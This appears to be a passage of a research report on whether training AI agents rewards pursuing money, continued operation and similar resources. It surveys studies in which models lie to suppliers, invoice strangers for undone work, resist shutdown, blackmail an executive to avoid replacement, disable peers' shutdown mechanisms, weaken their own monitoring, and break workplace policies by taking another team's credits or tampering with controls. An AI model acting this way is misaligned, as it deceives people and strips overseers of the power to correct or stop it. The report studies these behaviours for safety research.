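Andon Labs found that the most successful models negotiated persistently or found better suppliers, and kept working at a steady rate all year. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese media report, Claude Fable 5.2 missed wholesale prices because it placed only small orders, and it paid 40% more for the same goods because it bargained weakly. It also recognized the benchmark, recalled details from the original paper and suspected that its suppliers were fake. Andon Labs thinks the model's reluctance to take risks explains only part of its result.

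Claude Opus 4.8 lost money in more obvious ways. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model sent about thirty times as much cash to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run. Opus 4.8 also accepted prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated, and often left its vending machine mostly empty.

Some of the savings came from lying. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a run in which Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, which the competitor then matched. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that a supplier had never charged it for. Scoring only the final balance gives these gains full credit.

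None of this shows whether a model values money for its own sake, because the goal in its prompt is to maximize its balance. The budget-transfer task in the Instrumental Choices benchmark is more informative because the model isn't scored on the extra money.

### Agents with real shops

In Anthropic's Project Vend, a Claude model called Claudius ran a small shop with real customers. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) reports that the first phase was unprofitable, partly because customers talked the agent into discounts. For the second phase, Anthropic gave it a customer database, better inventory records and an AI "CEO". Results improved, but Anthropic also changed the model and the instructions, so it isn't clear which change helped.

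By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven agent-run vending machines in offices, with total sales above $14,000 (*Safety Report August 2025*, 2025). The company later gave an agent a lease and a budget for a café in Stockholm. The headline of PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) suggests the café started well, but ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* reports that Gemini lost $6,000 there before a GPT model took over. An AI-run store in San Francisco was also losing money in September 2026 (Slashdot, *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store*, 2026).

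Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* is the closest thing to a controlled comparison. Three models each started five online businesses of their own devising, with $1,000 for each business. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that each business had a bank account, a debit card and a way to take card payments. All 15 lost money:

| Model | Total sales | Average loss per business |
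|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

Astra ranked first without selling anything, having spent only $65 per business on advertising. An agent that spent nothing would have beaten all of these agents. The advertising might have paid off over a longer period, but having capital to spend did not help them in 77 hours.

Real shops are poorly suited to reinforcement learning. GRPO needs several attempts from the same starting point, and a developer can't reset a real shop. The developer could still train a model to imitate records of its more successful weeks running a shop.

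### Do developers train on business tasks?

The best public evidence that a leading laboratory has trained on commercial tasks comes from Anthropic. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Opus 4.7's training included a component on business skills and robustness against adversarial agents. Anthropic left it out of Opus 4.8's training after finding that it contributed to dishonesty and other misbehavior.

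The effect on Vending-Bench 2 seems to have been large. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 gives these final balances:

| Reasoning setting | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | $10,937 | $2,992 |
| High | $7,971 | $5,787 |

In *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz also thinks that removing this training probably explains the model's weaker performance in adversarial situations. It can't explain the whole drop, though, because the drop was 73% at the maximum setting and only 27% at the high one. Andon Labs suggests that Opus 4.8 reasoned for so long at the maximum setting that its context filled up more often, which made it forget more.

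Anthropic has not published how it scored the business training. The tasks may have rewarded a growing balance, as Vending-Bench does, or they may have been short negotiations in which a language model judged the outcome. It also isn't known whether later Claude models had similar training. Andon Labs argues in *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) that models misbehave when their training environments reward it, but the company inferred this from behavior without seeing the environments.

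A simulated business appeals to developers partly because a program can score it by reading the balance, without a judge. Two attempts also rarely end with exactly the same balance, so GRPO almost always has a difference to learn from. The main drawback is cost, since a run of Vending-Bench 2 involves 3,000 to 6,000 messages. At the prices in the table above, eight attempts would cost about $830 with GPT-6 Sol and $6,500 with Astra. Long business simulations are probably rare in training for this reason, but cost alone doesn't rule them out, because developers pay less than this to run their own models and could simulate a month instead of a year.

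### Payments, prices and running costs

Agents could already make payments before these experiments with bank accounts. In 2025, Coinbase launched x402, a protocol that lets a website respond to an agent's request with a price. The agent's wallet signs a payment, usually in a digital currency tied to the dollar, and the agent repeats the request with the payment attached. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced the same year, the user signs a mandate that specifies what the agent may buy.

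Money is a constraint under a mandate, but it can help an agent reach its goal when each request has a price. Suppose an agent has $1 to answer a question, and a paid database charges 20 cents per query. If each query raises the agent's chance of answering correctly, the agent has a reason to want more than $1. In search training, ProMSA's penalty for each tool call is roughly equivalent to a price, but it is subtracted from the score, so the agent has no balance to increase.

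If agents have to pay for their own processing, they need money for every task. This has been tried mostly in simulations and experiments. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, the benchmark's prompt sets a price of $100 per million output tokens, equal to 50 days' rent for the vending machine's location. An agent that thinks longer therefore has less money to buy stock.

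In the simulation, agents easily earn enough to cover their real charges. GPT-6 Sol made a profit of about $13,900 for $104 in charges, or $134 per dollar, while Astra and Opus 5.5 each made about $18 per dollar. Agents have done very badly with real customers. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each received $300 and a computer and were told to make as much money as possible. In 72 hours they used about $2,800 of processing, a third more than their combined starting capital, and brought in no revenue. One agent billed strangers $12,431 for work it had not done, and Bottleneck Labs canceled the invoices.

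### Will money stay rare in training?

One view is that money poses little risk because few training tasks involve getting any. Turner's argument applies only if training repeatedly reinforces acquiring the same thing, and coding and search tasks usually involve nothing to earn or buy. On this view, an agent that moves money where it shouldn't is following an instruction too zealously or repeating something from its training text, as ROME may have been when it mined cryptocurrency.

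The opposing view is that this is temporary, because companies will want agents that buy, sell and negotiate, and developers will train them to do it. Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues (2026) point out in *Claude Coke* that people already deploy agents for economic gain. They found that businesses run by agents often went bankrupt in their simulation, and that pressure to recover losses can change which tools an agent chooses, sometimes in favor of harmful ones. A model also learns about money before its first agentic task, because its training text is full of people who want money, work for it and commit crimes to get it. Reinforcement learning could therefore strengthen an existing idea instead of building a new one.

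The first view is right about current training, as far as anyone outside the laboratories can tell. But it leaves out that the rarity of money in training tasks also limits what an agent can learn about restraint, because a coding task with no money in it can't teach an agent to turn money down.

The argument from training text is weaker than it looks. The same text contains many accountants, cashiers and purchasing managers who handle large sums every day without trying to keep them, and an assistant spending a user's money resembles them more than it resembles a miser. The Bottleneck Labs agents didn't behave like misers either. Almost all of them chose to sleep for most of the experiment, and one slept for more than 40 hours straight. Sleeping reduces processing costs, and the agents may have run out of ideas, but an agent with a strong desire for money would presumably have kept trying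 to earn it.

A greater concern is that a business simulation rewards money directly. If a model is trained on many such tasks, its developer has made money the goal from the start, not just a means to one. The model might then keep maximizing balances when its user wants something else, such as fair treatment of a supplier. Anthropic's experience with Opus 4.7 is a limited warning, since Anthropic found dishonesty but did not report that the model had become greedy.

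### The estimate

The table estimates how often money plays each role.

| Family | Score | Constraint | Means | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0–1% | 0–1% | 0–1% | task descriptions |
| Terminal work | 0–1% | 0–1% | 0–1% | task descriptions |
| Web and computer use | 0–1% | 10–30% | 0–2% | shopping and booking tasks |
| Customer service | 0–1% | 20–60% | 0–1% | one benchmark's policies |
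| Search and research | 0–1% | 0–1% | 0–1% | search tools that are free to the agent |
| Office workflows | 0–1% | 5–20% | 0–2% | task descriptions |
| Machine-learning engineering | 0–1% | 0–5% | 0–5% | little direct evidence |
| Business simulation | 90–100% | 90–100% | 90–100% | the rules of Vending-Bench 2; descriptions of similar simulations |

If we use the task counts published for MiMo-V2-Flash and apply the office figures to its synthetic applications, money would be a constraint in about 1–4% of agentic tasks and a means in about 0–1%. Those counts include no business simulations. If simulations made up 5% of a developer's tasks, money would be a means in roughly 5–6% of all its tasks, and in nearly all of those the agent would have to earn most of the money itself. The estimate depends almost entirely on how many business simulations the leading laboratories use, and the only public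 clue is one training component that Anthropic dropped.

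## Does training reward staying in operation, or only not giving up?

An agent that has stopped running can't read a file, spend money or submit an answer. Almost every agentic task therefore requires continued operation, meaning that the agent's process, instance or weights stay in use. But an agent can work hard to finish a task without caring whether it keeps running. Four kinds of behavior are easy to confuse:

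- Persistence: the agent tries again after an error or a failed attempt.
- Using the whole budget: it keeps working until it runs out of turns or time.
- Meeting a deadline: it submits its work before the limit.
- Preventing shutdown: it acts to stop someone from ending its own process.

Suppose a rented machine fails during a long computation, and the agent moves the computation to another machine. The agent may be trying to recover from the failure, use its remaining hours or meet a deadline. If the agent runs on that machine, it may also be trying to keep itself in operation. The transcript could show the same commands in every case. Persistence is enough to explain why GPT-5.6 Sol copied access tokens to restart a stalled job.

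### How training episodes end

*SWE-Master* (2026), which describes training an open coding agent, lists the ways an attempt can end. The agent can submit its work, reach a limit (150 turns, 90 minutes or a maximum number of tokens), or lose its container to a hardware fault. After each turn, the agent sees how many turns remain, but it has no way to get more. The developers exclude attempts that end in container failure from learning.

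In this setup, nobody tries to shut the agent down and it can't extend its own run, so resisting shutdown earns no reward. Because the setup supplies continued operation, comparing attempts can't directly reinforce seeking it.

Attempts differ in whether they finish in time. Early in SWE-Master's training, about 20% of attempts reached a limit, often because the agent kept writing and revising tests instead of submitting. These attempts earned no reward, although 24.3% of them had already fixed the bug. The developers then started grading unfinished work and gave it half the usual reward if it passed.

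Their version of GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the average of the others in its group. Suppose one of four attempts submits a correct fix (reward 1), one has a correct fix when it reaches the limit (0.5), and two fail (0). Their advantages are:

- submitted and correct: 1 − 0.5/3 = +0.83
- cut off but correct: 0.5 − 1/3 = +0.17
- failed: 0 − 1.5/3 = −0.50 each

Training therefore reinforces ending the run as soon as the work is good enough, which discourages any tendency to keep running for its own sake.

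Other developers treat cut-off attempts differently. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026), on research agents, and *ScienceIDE* (2026), on scientific programming, exclude the text of these attempts from the update but keep their scores in the group's average. Reaching the limit then brings no direct penalty, and a completed success scores better relative to the average.

In a few setups, how long a model keeps running depends on what it does. *ESPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on mathematics, ending an attempt and scoring it as a failure once a running measure of the model's errors gets too high. The model keeps running only while its reasoning looks sound, but the obvious way to achieve that is to reason well. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) instead stops coding attempts partway and scores the unfinished work, so being cut off doesn't itself mean an attempt has failed. In Vending-Bench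 2, an agent must stay solvent to keep operating.

### Learning not to give up

An agent persists more in some attempts than in others, and the environment can't provide persistence the way it provides a password. Training can therefore reinforce persistence directly, but it can also teach an agent to stop too soon.

*Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) trained web agents by having them imitate their own successful attempts under different step limits. With a limit of five steps, agents learned quickly but later often stopped too early, even when they had many more steps available. Only short attempts could succeed during training, so the agents had never seen a long one pay off. With a limit of 20, they learned slowly and at first came to associate success with actions such as clicking random links. Raising the limit gradually worked better, as the results on 427 tasks on live websites show:

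| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 55.8% |
| Fixed limit of 10 steps | 59.1% |
| Fixed limit of 30 steps | 45.2% |
| Limit rising from 10 to 30 steps | 64.8% |

*Long-MDR* (2026) similarly raises the limit in stages, up to 75 turns, because its research agents initially spent extra turns on searches that had already gone wrong. *LexiHorizon* (2026) rewards persistence more directly, with a limited bonus for additional tool calls. The agent gets the bonus only if its answer earns some reward, so it can't gain by searching endlessly and failing.

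Standard reinforcement learning may not correct early stopping by itself. Sarch, Wu and colleagues (*Learning to Persist in Visual Search*, 2026) trained models to find small details in large images by zooming in on one region at a time. Before training, 75–85% of two models' failures came from giving up or answering too early. With standard reinforcement learning, one model's accuracy on hard problems rose from 42.5% to 53.8% in the first ten training steps, but ended at 50.0%.

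The team then changed what happened after a wrong answer. The software removed the answer, added a sentence encouraging the model to look elsewhere, and forced it to use the zoom tool again. Between 18% and 29% of the failed attempts then succeeded, which gave the training algorithm more groups that mixed successes with failures. The algorithm also penalized the wrong answers, and the model learned to judge whether an answer was ready. Accuracy on hard problems rose to 66.0%.

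Making the conventionally trained model use all its turns raised its accuracy on hard problems only to 52.8%, so most of the gain came from learning how to continue. The model trained to persist also stopped too early 14 percentage points less often than the conventionally trained one. However, the basic reward in these experiments favored solving problems in fewer turns, and standard training might have taught more persistence without that incentive.

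### How often trying again helps

Terminal tasks give the clearest count of successes that involved recovering from a failure. Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, made this count for a small model they had trained to imitate a stronger model's recorded attempts, varying the number of tokens they kept from each attempt.

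| Tokens kept | Successful attempts | Successes that involved recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 78 | 61 (78%) |
| 8,000 | 97 | 72 (74%) |
| 12,000 | 111 | 82 (74%) |
| 16,000 | 110 | 83 (75%) |

About three quarters of the successful attempts would presumably have failed if the agent had given up when something went wrong. The agent learned more recovery from longer recordings, up to 12,000 tokens. Beyond that length, the number of successes leveled off, while the average successful attempt grew from 10.8 steps to 12.7. Dang and colleagues interpret the extra steps as over-persistence. The agent was trained by imitation, so these results don't show what reinforcement learning would have done.

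Persistence is even more useful in machine-learning engineering, where programs often crash. According to *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026), an agent that simply kept trying fixed 86.2% of its runs of consecutive errors, after an average of 6.43 attempts. The agent needed less persistence when the system kept a list of failed approaches, fixing 96.8% of such runs in an average of 1.40 attempts.

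Long tasks also require an agent to budget its time. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), 79% of the 660 unsuccessful runs reached the 90-minute limit with the agent still working. Their average scores ranged from 0.10 to 0.35 depending on the model, so they weren't close to finishing. These agents persisted but couldn't turn their progress into a finished product in time.

Agents with longer time limits often leave much of their time unused. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined runs on two collections of engineering tasks that report scores as the agent works. On AutoLab, where agents have 2 to 12 hours, 66% of runs ended because the agent decided to stop, typically after about a third of the allotted time. On FrontierSWE, 77% of runs ended before the 20-hour limit.

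Agents usually stopped just after submitting something, whether or not it had improved their score. On AutoLab, 87% of the agents that stopped claimed to have completed the work, and agents checked the time in only 10% of all runs. Stopping also lost them points, since comparable runs of the same model on the same task that kept going gained another 4.8 points out of 100 on AutoLab and 7.2 on FrontierSWE.

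This is hard to reconcile with a strong desire to stay in operation. The agents could have kept running for hours, and the task gave them a good reason to, but they chose to stop. However, they may not have thought of ending a run as ceasing to operate. A model that cared about the survival of its weights would have no particular reason to prolong one session.

### What models do when told they will be shut down

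Models can rarely prevent shutdown during training, so the main evidence comes from experiments on trained models. In 2025, Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organization, gave thirteen models a series of math problems. Partway through, a message warned that requesting the next problem would shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it answered further problems anyway.

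According to the summary in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026), OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88–95% of runs. When the prompt told them to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when the prompt clarified that it should comply even if this interrupted its task, and to 2% when the prompt said that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

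In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind's interpretability team traced much of this behavior to unclear instructions. They built a similar environment and varied what they told Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table shows how often the model shut down immediately, over 1,000 episodes per condition.

| What the model was told | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
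| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| It might receive a shutdown message and must comply | 84% |
| Complying took precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model would replace it | 100% |
| Nothing in advance, but the message came after it had finished the task | 100% |

The 7% figure exaggerates resistance because any action other than complying counted as a refusal, including submitting early or trying to save answers. In the second condition, the model raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge in 89% of the episodes where it didn't comply. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied every time in the last three conditions.

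The final condition comes close to a useless-resource test of continued operation, since the model had no work left that required it to keep running. The model never refused in 1,000 episodes, so the true refusal rate is probably below 0.3%. But it was still following an instruction, and its tendency to obey could have hidden a weaker preference for staying in operation. A better test would let an agent choose whether to give up a few points to keep running after it had finished, without instructing it either way.

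Palisade's follow-up found that clearer instructions reduced resistance but didn't eliminate it in every model. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's wording in their environment and found it less effective than theirs. One of the Palisade researchers has since agreed that the behavior came largely from a drive to complete the task, and said the team had never attributed it to a survival drive. The researcher added that someone who searches long enough can find a prompt that removes almost any particular behavior. One prompt's success is therefore weak evidence of what a model will do in other situations.

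People still disagree about how much it matters that a model resists shutdown in order to complete its task. In the discussion of the reanalysis, one of its authors distinguished a model that resists because shutdown would interrupt its present task from one that training has made generally inclined to preserve itself. Clear instructions should control the first kind of model. A critic replied that this distinction is not very reassuring, because a model could conclude in each new task that shutdown would interfere. It would then resist across many tasks without valuing its own operation. Both positions fit the data, but only a general inclination to preserve itself would make continued operation an intrinsic goal for the model.

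Another commenter cited an experiment that is harder to explain this way. Anthropic had found that most of the models it tested would blackmail a fictional executive to avoid being replaced, even when they had no explicit goal and the replacement shared their priorities. But the *Fortune* article *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes later Google DeepMind research that found such behavior depended largely on prompts stressing the goal's importance, and that the rate fell to almost nothing without that language.

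Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, distinguish a model's capability to avoid shutdown from its propensity to do so, and criticize research on AI scheming for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions. The condition in which Gemini had already finished its task is a good example of a control, because it separates resistance aimed at finishing the task from resistance aimed at staying in operation. Resistance in the middle of a task, however frequent, could be either.

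### Models that protect other models

Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, found that models also protect each other. They asked a model to evaluate another AI model or manage its files, in situations where doing the job properly would lead to the other model's shutdown. All eight models sometimes protected the other model, at rates of up to 99%, although nobody had told them to. The rates were higher when the two models had cooperated well before.

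Kahn also gives figures from the first version of the work, published in March 2026. Gemini 3 Flash disabled a trusted peer's shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own in 31% of trials when a peer was present, but in 1% without one. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse openly and argue that the shutdown was unethical.

These rates are high, but they are weak evidence that models have learned to value their own operation. Protecting another model doesn't help with the assigned task, so a drive to finish that task can't explain it. *Peer preservation in LLMs*, which replicated and extended the work, found the same general pattern, though its rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original ones by more than 20 percentage points. When the researchers replaced the AI peer with a human employee who might be fired, models protected the person about as much. That suggests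 a general reluctance to harm a colleague, or a tendency to play the loyal colleague, more than an attachment to AI systems.

The replication also tested the open model OLMo-3-7B at three stages of training. The combined rate of four kinds of protective behavior was 16.3% after supervised fine-tuning, 17.5% after training on preferences and 15.1% in the final model. In this model, at least, the tendency already existed after supervised fine-tuning, and later training did little to increase it.

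### How persistence could become self-preservation

Training teaches agents to deal with whatever prevents them from finishing, such as a missing file, a crashed program or a rejected command. A safety system or a shutdown notice in the middle of a task could look like another obstacle. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its monitoring. The company said this could be "benign" over-persistence but could not satisfactorily explain it.

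An agent that treats shutdown as an obstacle will resist it only while it has work to do. Training could reinforce something closer to self-preservation only if the agent's continued operation were at risk and its actions affected that risk. Tasks with interruptions, restarts or expiring machines could meet both conditions.

Suppose an agent's machine will expire before its task is finished, and the agent can move to a new one. In a group of eight attempts, four agents move and three of them succeed, while the four that stay all fail. The mean score is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so moving has an average advantage of about +0.77 and staying has one of about −0.77. The algorithm would reinforce moving, which keeps the agent's process alive. If machines expired in many kinds of task, the agent might learn a general rule of staying in operation. Longer episodes would leave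 more time for such interruptions.

Whether training rewards staying in operation depends largely on what has to survive for the task to succeed. If the software restarts the agent and restores its files, the agent only has to save its work, and training reinforces good record-keeping. The agent has a reason to protect its process only if the task fails when that process ends. It would have a reason to protect its weights only if someone might delete or replace them before the task was done, which doesn't happen in an ordinary training task.

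Common interruptions don't threaten the agent's operation. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) made tools fail at random during training. A small model still learned well when up to 5% of calls failed, but learned more slowly at 10%. The agent kept running after each failure, so these failures could teach it to retry or work around a broken tool, but not to protect itself.

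Agents trained without restarts may handle them badly. In *Evaluating Agents Across Runtime Contracts* (2026), an agent had learned to inspect and select items with software that kept its working state between calls. When the software stopped keeping that state, the agent spent its calls reconstructing what it had lost and ran out of turns in 23 of 25 episodes. A developer would have good reason to train agents on restarts, which could teach them to keep better records, to avoid restarts, or both.

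To separate staying in operation from not giving up, a developer could include tasks in which the agent should accept an interruption, for example because a user asks it to stop or another agent will take over. The Instrumental Choices benchmark includes tasks with expiring machines, which could help test what agents have learned.

### The estimates

The table gives estimates of how often persistence raises the chance of success and how often an agent can earn reward by keeping itself in operation. Staying in operation is useful in nearly 100% of tasks in every family, but the environment almost always keeps the agent running.

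| Family | Persistence helps | Agent's own operation is at stake | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 50–80% | 0–1% | one developer's account of how attempts end |
| Terminal work | 60–90% | 0–2% | counts of successful recoveries |
| Web and computer use | 30–70% | 0–1% | training with different step limits |
| Customer service | 10–40% | 0–1% | task descriptions |
| Search and research | 60–90% | 0–1% | training studies, including one on visual search |
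| Office workflows | 30–60% | 0–1% | task descriptions |
| Machine-learning engineering | 80–100% | 0–5% | records of error recovery; little evidence on interruptions |
| Business simulation | 80–100% | 90–100% | the rules of Vending-Bench 2 |

Based on the task counts published for MiMo-V2-Flash, with the office figures applied to its synthetic applications, persistence helps in about 52–82% of agentic tasks, and an agent's own operation is at stake in about 0–1%. Business simulations would raise the 0–1% figure, but an agent in Vending-Bench 2 stays in operation by paying its bills, which is part of running the business well. Tasks in which an agent could earn reward by preventing someone from shutting it down are probably far rarer, though this is a guess based on how public environments end their episodes. A developer that trains agents on unreliable or expiring machines could have many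 more tasks in which staying in operation earns reward.

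## Do trained agents pursue these resources more than their tasks require?

Reinforcement learning should make agents better at getting resources that help with their tasks, so a rise in resource seeking during training isn't evidence of an intrinsic goal. Cases where an agent takes a resource its task doesn't require are more informative.

### What training on AppWorld changed

*Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents* (2025) trained a model on AppWorld, the simulated everyday apps where an agent must look up passwords before logging in. The table shows how the model's behavior changed on the benchmark's development tasks.

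| Measure | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation look-ups per attempt | 3.0 | 4.7 |
| Uses of the word "dummy" per attempt | 0.18 | 0.029 |
| Rate of giving up after a failed call to an app | 0.23 | 0.076 |

The word "dummy" usually marked a placeholder that the agent had made up, such as a fake password. An invented password never works, so attempts that fetched the real one were more likely to succeed, and training could reinforce fetching it. The agent also learned to check how a function works before calling it and to continue after an error. In terms of the six resources, it sought more information, invented fewer credentials, and became more persistent.

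All three changes would raise the score, and there is little sign that the agent read too much. The average AppWorld task uses 9.5 different functions, about twice the number of look-ups the trained agent made. Some look-ups may still have been unnecessary, since an average doesn't separate useful look-ups from useless ones.

Nearly every AppWorld task requires a login, and the graders don't penalize reading passwords a task doesn't need. An agent that wanted passwords for their own sake would therefore look much like one that only wanted to log in. A developer could tell them apart by adding tasks that need no login and counting how often the agent fetched passwords anyway.

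These figures come from early 2025, and training on AppWorld has improved since. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised a 14-billion-parameter model's completion rate by more than 50 percentage points.

### A model's reasoning about power, checkpoint by checkpoint

Alparslan studied what a model writes about such behavior, not what it does with tools. He took the prompts from InstrumentalEval, a benchmark that He and colleagues introduced in 2025 to test whether models trained by reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. The benchmark has 76 prompts about evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behavior, strategically appearing aligned, and deception. In one, the model is organizing a climate conference that skeptics might disrupt, and must describe its plans, including any steps that people might not notice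 right away.

Comparing different finished models can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the models also differ in size, data and safety training. Alparslan avoided this problem by testing 16 checkpoints of one open model, OLMo-3-7B. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 1, and answers scoring at least 0.5 counted as instrumental. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored the same answers as a check. The table shows six of the checkpoints.

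| Stage of training | Instrumental answers, according to GPT-4o | Agreement between the two judges |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| After preference training | 38.2% | 64.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 175 | 34.2% | 65.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% | 55.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% | 77.6% |
| Final model | 11.8% | 88.2% |

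The rate rose from 25.0% to 46.1% and then fell to 11.8%, but most of the rise came before reinforcement learning began. Preference training, which teaches a model to favor the better of two answers, had already raised the rate to 38.2%. The further rise to 46.1% was a difference of only six prompts out of 76, and the rate was much lower at the checkpoints just before and after, so the peak may be mostly noise.

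The later decline is larger, from 29 instrumental answers after preference training to 9 in the final model. Compared with the model after supervised fine-tuning, the final model stopped giving instrumental answers to 13 prompts and started giving them to 3. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven only about 2% of the time. In a larger model from the same family, the rate of instrumental answers fell from 35.5% after supervised fine-tuning to 22.4% in the final model.

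The two judges agreed on 69% of answers on average, but this probably overstates how well their judgments matched. In nearly every row of the table, the two percentages add up to about 100%, as would happen if Gemini marked almost nothing as instrumental and the judges agreed only on answers that GPT-4o also did not mark as instrumental. After supervised fine-tuning, the average gap between their scores was 0.303, the same as GPT-4o's average score, which also suggests that Gemini gave nearly every answer a zero. The whole pattern therefore depends on GPT-4o's judgment.

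Response length may matter too. Alparslan limited each response to 1,024 tokens, and this version of OLMo-3 reasons before it answers. If training lengthened its reasoning, the limit may have cut off more of its later responses before they reached a plan.

Even if the decline is real, it is weak evidence about agents. OLMo-3's reinforcement learning relied on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as math problems. Apart from longer thinking, a math problem offers none of the resources agents can seek, so it can't teach a model to pursue them or to leave them alone. Alparslan suggests that rewarding only correct answers gives a model little incentive for broader strategies, and that later training may have made instrumental answers less likely without removing whatever produced them.

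### Seven shortcuts at work

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on agents with tools. It uses seven workplace tasks in a terminal, each with an official way to finish and a shortcut. The prompt gives the objective but not the shortcut, which the agent discovers from policies, logs and tools as it works.

| Task | Official route | Shortcut | Closest resource |
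|---|---|---|---|
| Cover a cloud-budget shortfall | scale down services, request an extension | take credits from another team | money |
| Pass an audit of a token ledger | reconcile the accounts | make a transfer involving a restricted reserve | money |
| Submit a GPU job before a deadline | use the assigned account, request more quota | use an elevated account | compute and credentials |
| Continue a software deployment | pause for maintenance | override the maintenance controls | permissions |
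| Save a training run before it ends | export the weights, request an extension | disable the cost or shutdown controls | compute and continued operation |
| Finish an analysis on an expiring machine | submit with the official tool, request an extension | tamper with the controls that retire the machine | continued operation |
| Resolve support tickets | use the official handoff queue | leave hidden notes for later sessions | stored notes |

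Some of these shortcuts, such as overriding a maintenance window, aren't standard examples of instrumental convergence. No task covers gathering information, the most broadly useful of the six resources.

Ten models attempted each task three times under each of eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs. Programs checked the final state of the system for signs of the shortcut, and the researchers added two cases after reading the records. Agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. The table shows the number of shortcut runs in each condition, with some counts calculated from the published differences between conditions.

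| Condition | Shortcut cases in 210 runs |
|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden but useful | 4 |
| Someone is monitoring the agent | 6 |
| The policy on the shortcut is vague | 14 |
| Success is critical | 4 |
| Success is critical, with existential language | 3 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

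Blocking the official route raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, while raising the stakes described in the prompt had almost no effect, so the agents were responding to how useful the shortcut was.

The condition in which the shortcut was permitted but useless comes closest to testing whether agents pursue resources they don't need. Agents took the shortcut 7.6 percentage points less often in that condition than when it was permitted and useful. The policy allowed the shortcut in both cases, so rule-following can't explain the difference. Agents also took the shortcut 37 times as often when it was forbidden but needed as when it was permitted but not needed. This is strong evidence that they mostly pursued these resources as a means to complete their tasks.

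The 5.1% figure can overstate or understate how often agents break policy. It includes 18 cases where the policy permitted the shortcut and 37 where the agent had no other way to finish. Excluding the three conditions that produced those cases, agents broke the policy in 31 of 1,050 runs (3.0%). But the official route is sometimes blocked in ordinary work, and the rate was 17.6% in runs where it was blocked.

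### Which models and which resources

Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases. Gemini 3 Flash took the shortcut in 17.3% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never did. The other six models took it in at most 6.5% of their runs. All ten presumably had plenty of reinforcement learning, so something else in their training must explain much of the difference. Newer models may behave differently.

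The budget transfer, the maintenance override and the expiring machine accounted for 73 of the 86 cases. The details of each task seem to matter more than the resource, so these counts don't show that agents particularly want money, permissions or continued operation. The ledger audit also involved money, and the training-run task also involved keeping something in operation, but these two produced few cases. In the budget transfer, by contrast, moving another team's credits took one command and fixed the shortfall immediately.

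These results also don't suggest that agents overreach most for the resources that help most often in training. Notes probably help in far more training tasks than money does, but agents seldom left hidden notes and often moved credits. However, the benchmark has only one or two tasks per resource, so it can't test that prediction properly.

### How the agents took the shortcuts

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues had three AI models examine the records of all 86 cases. The models classified 83 as the agent taking a shortcut to complete its task. In 74 of the 83, the agent had tried the official route first, and in 78 it connected the shortcut to its objective in writing. In 69, it had opened a relevant policy or warning beforehand. The other three cases look like false alarms. In two of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had declined to tamper with anything, but the detector seems to have flagged a command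 for reading files as an attempt to change them.

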